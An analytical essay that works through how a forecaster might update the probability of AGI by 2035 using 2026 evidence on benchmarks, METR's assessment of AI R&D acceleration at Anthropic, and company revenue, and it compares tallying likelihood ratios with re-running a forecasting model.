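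The ECI also tracks METR's time horizon. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, according to Epoch AI. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, then used the ECI as a "sanity check" and found that the ECI's growth had sped up too. This comparison is a good test of whether METR's choice of tasks produced the acceleration, but it adds little new evidence about AGI.

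Overlap can be harder to spot when one result is estimated from another. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a chart by Benjamin Todd that puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. The figure looks like a new METR measurement, but Todd estimated it from the AECI, so counting both would count the same evidence twice.

The effect of the mistake depends on where she puts the extra item. If she adds the ECI to the capability group, again with a ratio of 1.3 and a correlation of 0.7, her final credence rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. If she counts the ECI as a separate group, her credence rises from 58% to 65%.

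### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence for the doubling is the AECI's 1.9, which the forecaster has already counted.

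She hasn't counted METR's explanation for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. So for this group she takes it as given that Claude models improved this fast, and asks how much more likely the short hypothesis made it that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Many short timelines depend on AI accelerating its own development, so the explanation favours them.

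Several other figures mostly reflect one fact, which is that Anthropic's staff do much of their work with Claude:

- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, used the eightfold figure to argue that coding agents had made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.
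- Employees estimated in Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
- Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

If she gave each of the four a ratio of 1.2 and multiplied them, she would get 2.1. Kwa's estimate should add almost nothing once she has counted the number he started from. NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement should also add almost nothing, because he and METR had been looking at much the same data.

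Other results in this group point towards long timelines. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure matters because AGI by 2035 depends on how fast the whole field moves, and Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This could be consistent with METR's finding, since METR ruled out only training compute as the explanation, and money also buys staff and data.

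Naam's main evidence comes from inside other companies. Google's models succeeded 80% of the time on real internal tasks that take about nine minutes. OpenAI's models reached the same success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

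METR also found small gains in its own experiments. It let six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already heavily optimised, at a cost of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

The forecaster gives the whole group a ratio of 1.1. People who trust METR's judgement more than she does could defend a ratio of 2, but they would have to accept much of that judgement without seeing the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

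### Revenue that grew fast and then less fast

Press reports put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then gave the official figure, $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1*. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*.

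The filing also reported that revenue for the first nine months was up about 1,200% on the previous year, and that the number of customers who had brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from 950 to 11,900. Both figures describe the same sales, so they share one ratio. The headline net loss of $104 billion gets no ratio, because most of it came from changes in the accounting value of notes and derivatives.

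Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* describes two possible futures for the company, one in which revenue keeps growing exponentially and one in which demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation. Better models attract customers, so the forecaster asks how likely these sales were for someone who already knew the capability results. People who doubt that high scores translate into useful work would have expected sales to slow despite strong models, so she chooses a ratio of 0.9.

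This may be the easiest ratio in the tally to dispute. Even growing at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, and a ratio meant to cover the whole year shouldn't depend mainly on the last quarter. Someone who looked at the 1,200% could reasonably choose a ratio of 1.1, which would make the final credence 63%.

### The total and what it depends on

| | Capability results multiplied singly | Capability results as one group |
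|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Research automation | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Revenue and adoption | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Combined ratio | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Credence, starting from 50% | 79% | 58% |

The other two groups nearly cancel each other out, so almost all the difference comes from how the capability results are treated. The next table varies the ratio for research automation and the correlation among the capability results, and keeps the ratio for revenue at 0.9.

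| Correlation among capability results | Automation ratio 0.8 | Automation ratio 1.1 | Automation ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 79% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 64% | 72–77%* |
| 0.7 | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| 1 | 48% | 56% | 70% |

\* With revenue at 0.9, as in the other cells, this figure is 77%. It drops to 72% if the revenue ratio is 0.7.

Changing the correlation from 0.7 to 1 moves the forecast by only about two percentage points. The automation ratio matters much more, and a ratio of 3 for that group alone would bring her back to 79%. She would do better to work out what METR's findings mean than whether the correlation is 0.6 or 0.8.

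The tally still has to include the fact that AGI didn't arrive in 2026. If she had given it a 2% chance of arriving that year, including this lowers her 58% to 57%.

### Would she have expected a total like this?

She can check the total by asking how far a worse year would have lowered her estimate. Suppose that in January she put AGI by 2035 at 50% and gave a year about as good as this one a 60% chance. If such a year takes her to 58%, the other 40% of possible years must take her to 38% on average, since 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 38% is 50%. She can probably imagine lowering her estimate that far. If a year like this took her to 79%, a worse year would have to take her below 7% on average, and few people would come that close to ruling out AGI by 2035 because of one disappointing year.

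The size of the change is also unremarkable. A forecaster at 50% with ten years left should expect a typical yearly change of about 16 points, so a change of 8 points is fairly small for one year and 29 points is very large.

People with different expectations will get different totals from the same results. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Zvi had already made his large updates and made only minor ones after the report. They could all be updating correctly, but they shouldn't copy each other's ratios.

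Some later news could matter more than anything in the tally. Zvi reported in *AI #196*, at the end of November, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The forecaster should include this in her next tally, but she shouldn't give it a ratio of 1.3 just because it is another capability result. If she thought the proof was twice as likely under the short hypothesis, even after accounting for everything she had already counted, her probability would rise from 58% to 74%. If she thinks AI was going to succeed at mathematics early under either hypothesis, because computers can check proofs, her ratio might be close to 1.

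### Re-estimating the whole forecast instead

The alternative is to rebuild the forecast from a model at set intervals. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively plan to do this every quarter.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the forecaster thought in January that AGI needed about ten more years of progress at the old pace, with a one-in-six chance that it needed less than 3.7 years and a one-in-six chance of more than 27. (These invented numbers describe a lognormal distribution.) Ten years remained until the end of 2035, so her credence in AGI by then started at 50%. If progress now runs at 1.4 times the old pace for the whole decade, it will amount to 14 years of progress at the old pace, and her credence rises to 63%. At 1.9 times the old pace it rises to 74%, and if the acceleration ends at once it stays at 50%.

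All the capability results enter this model through one number, the pace of progress. Another benchmark score makes the estimate of that number slightly more precise but doesn't multiply the forecaster's odds again. The model is also easy to correct. When METR corrected its time horizon estimates in March, a forecaster with a model could replace the old data, whereas one keeping a tally had to find every entry that relied on them.

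But a model can only use results that it has an input for, and this one has no input for the nine-minute tasks at Google or a slowdown in sales. Its forecast also depends heavily on whether the faster pace lasts, which the 2026 results don't settle. Several forecasters have also changed a model's structure while adding new data, which makes it hard for readers to tell how much of the change in the forecast date comes from the data.

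A tally has the opposite strengths. It can take in any kind of news on the day it appears, and anyone who disagrees with a ratio can change it and recalculate. But nobody knows the ratios it needs, and an early mistake stays in the total until somebody notices it.

The two methods work well together if the forecaster keeps a tally between runs of the model and starts a new one after each run, because the model's new estimate already includes the old results. If the model gave her 58% and she then multiplied the odds by the year's combined ratio of 1.4, she would count all of 2026 twice and reach 66%. She can still compare the old tally with the new estimate. If the tally gives 58% and the model gives 74%, the most likely reason is that the model assumes Anthropic's pace will hold across the field for ten years, and she can decide whether she believes that.
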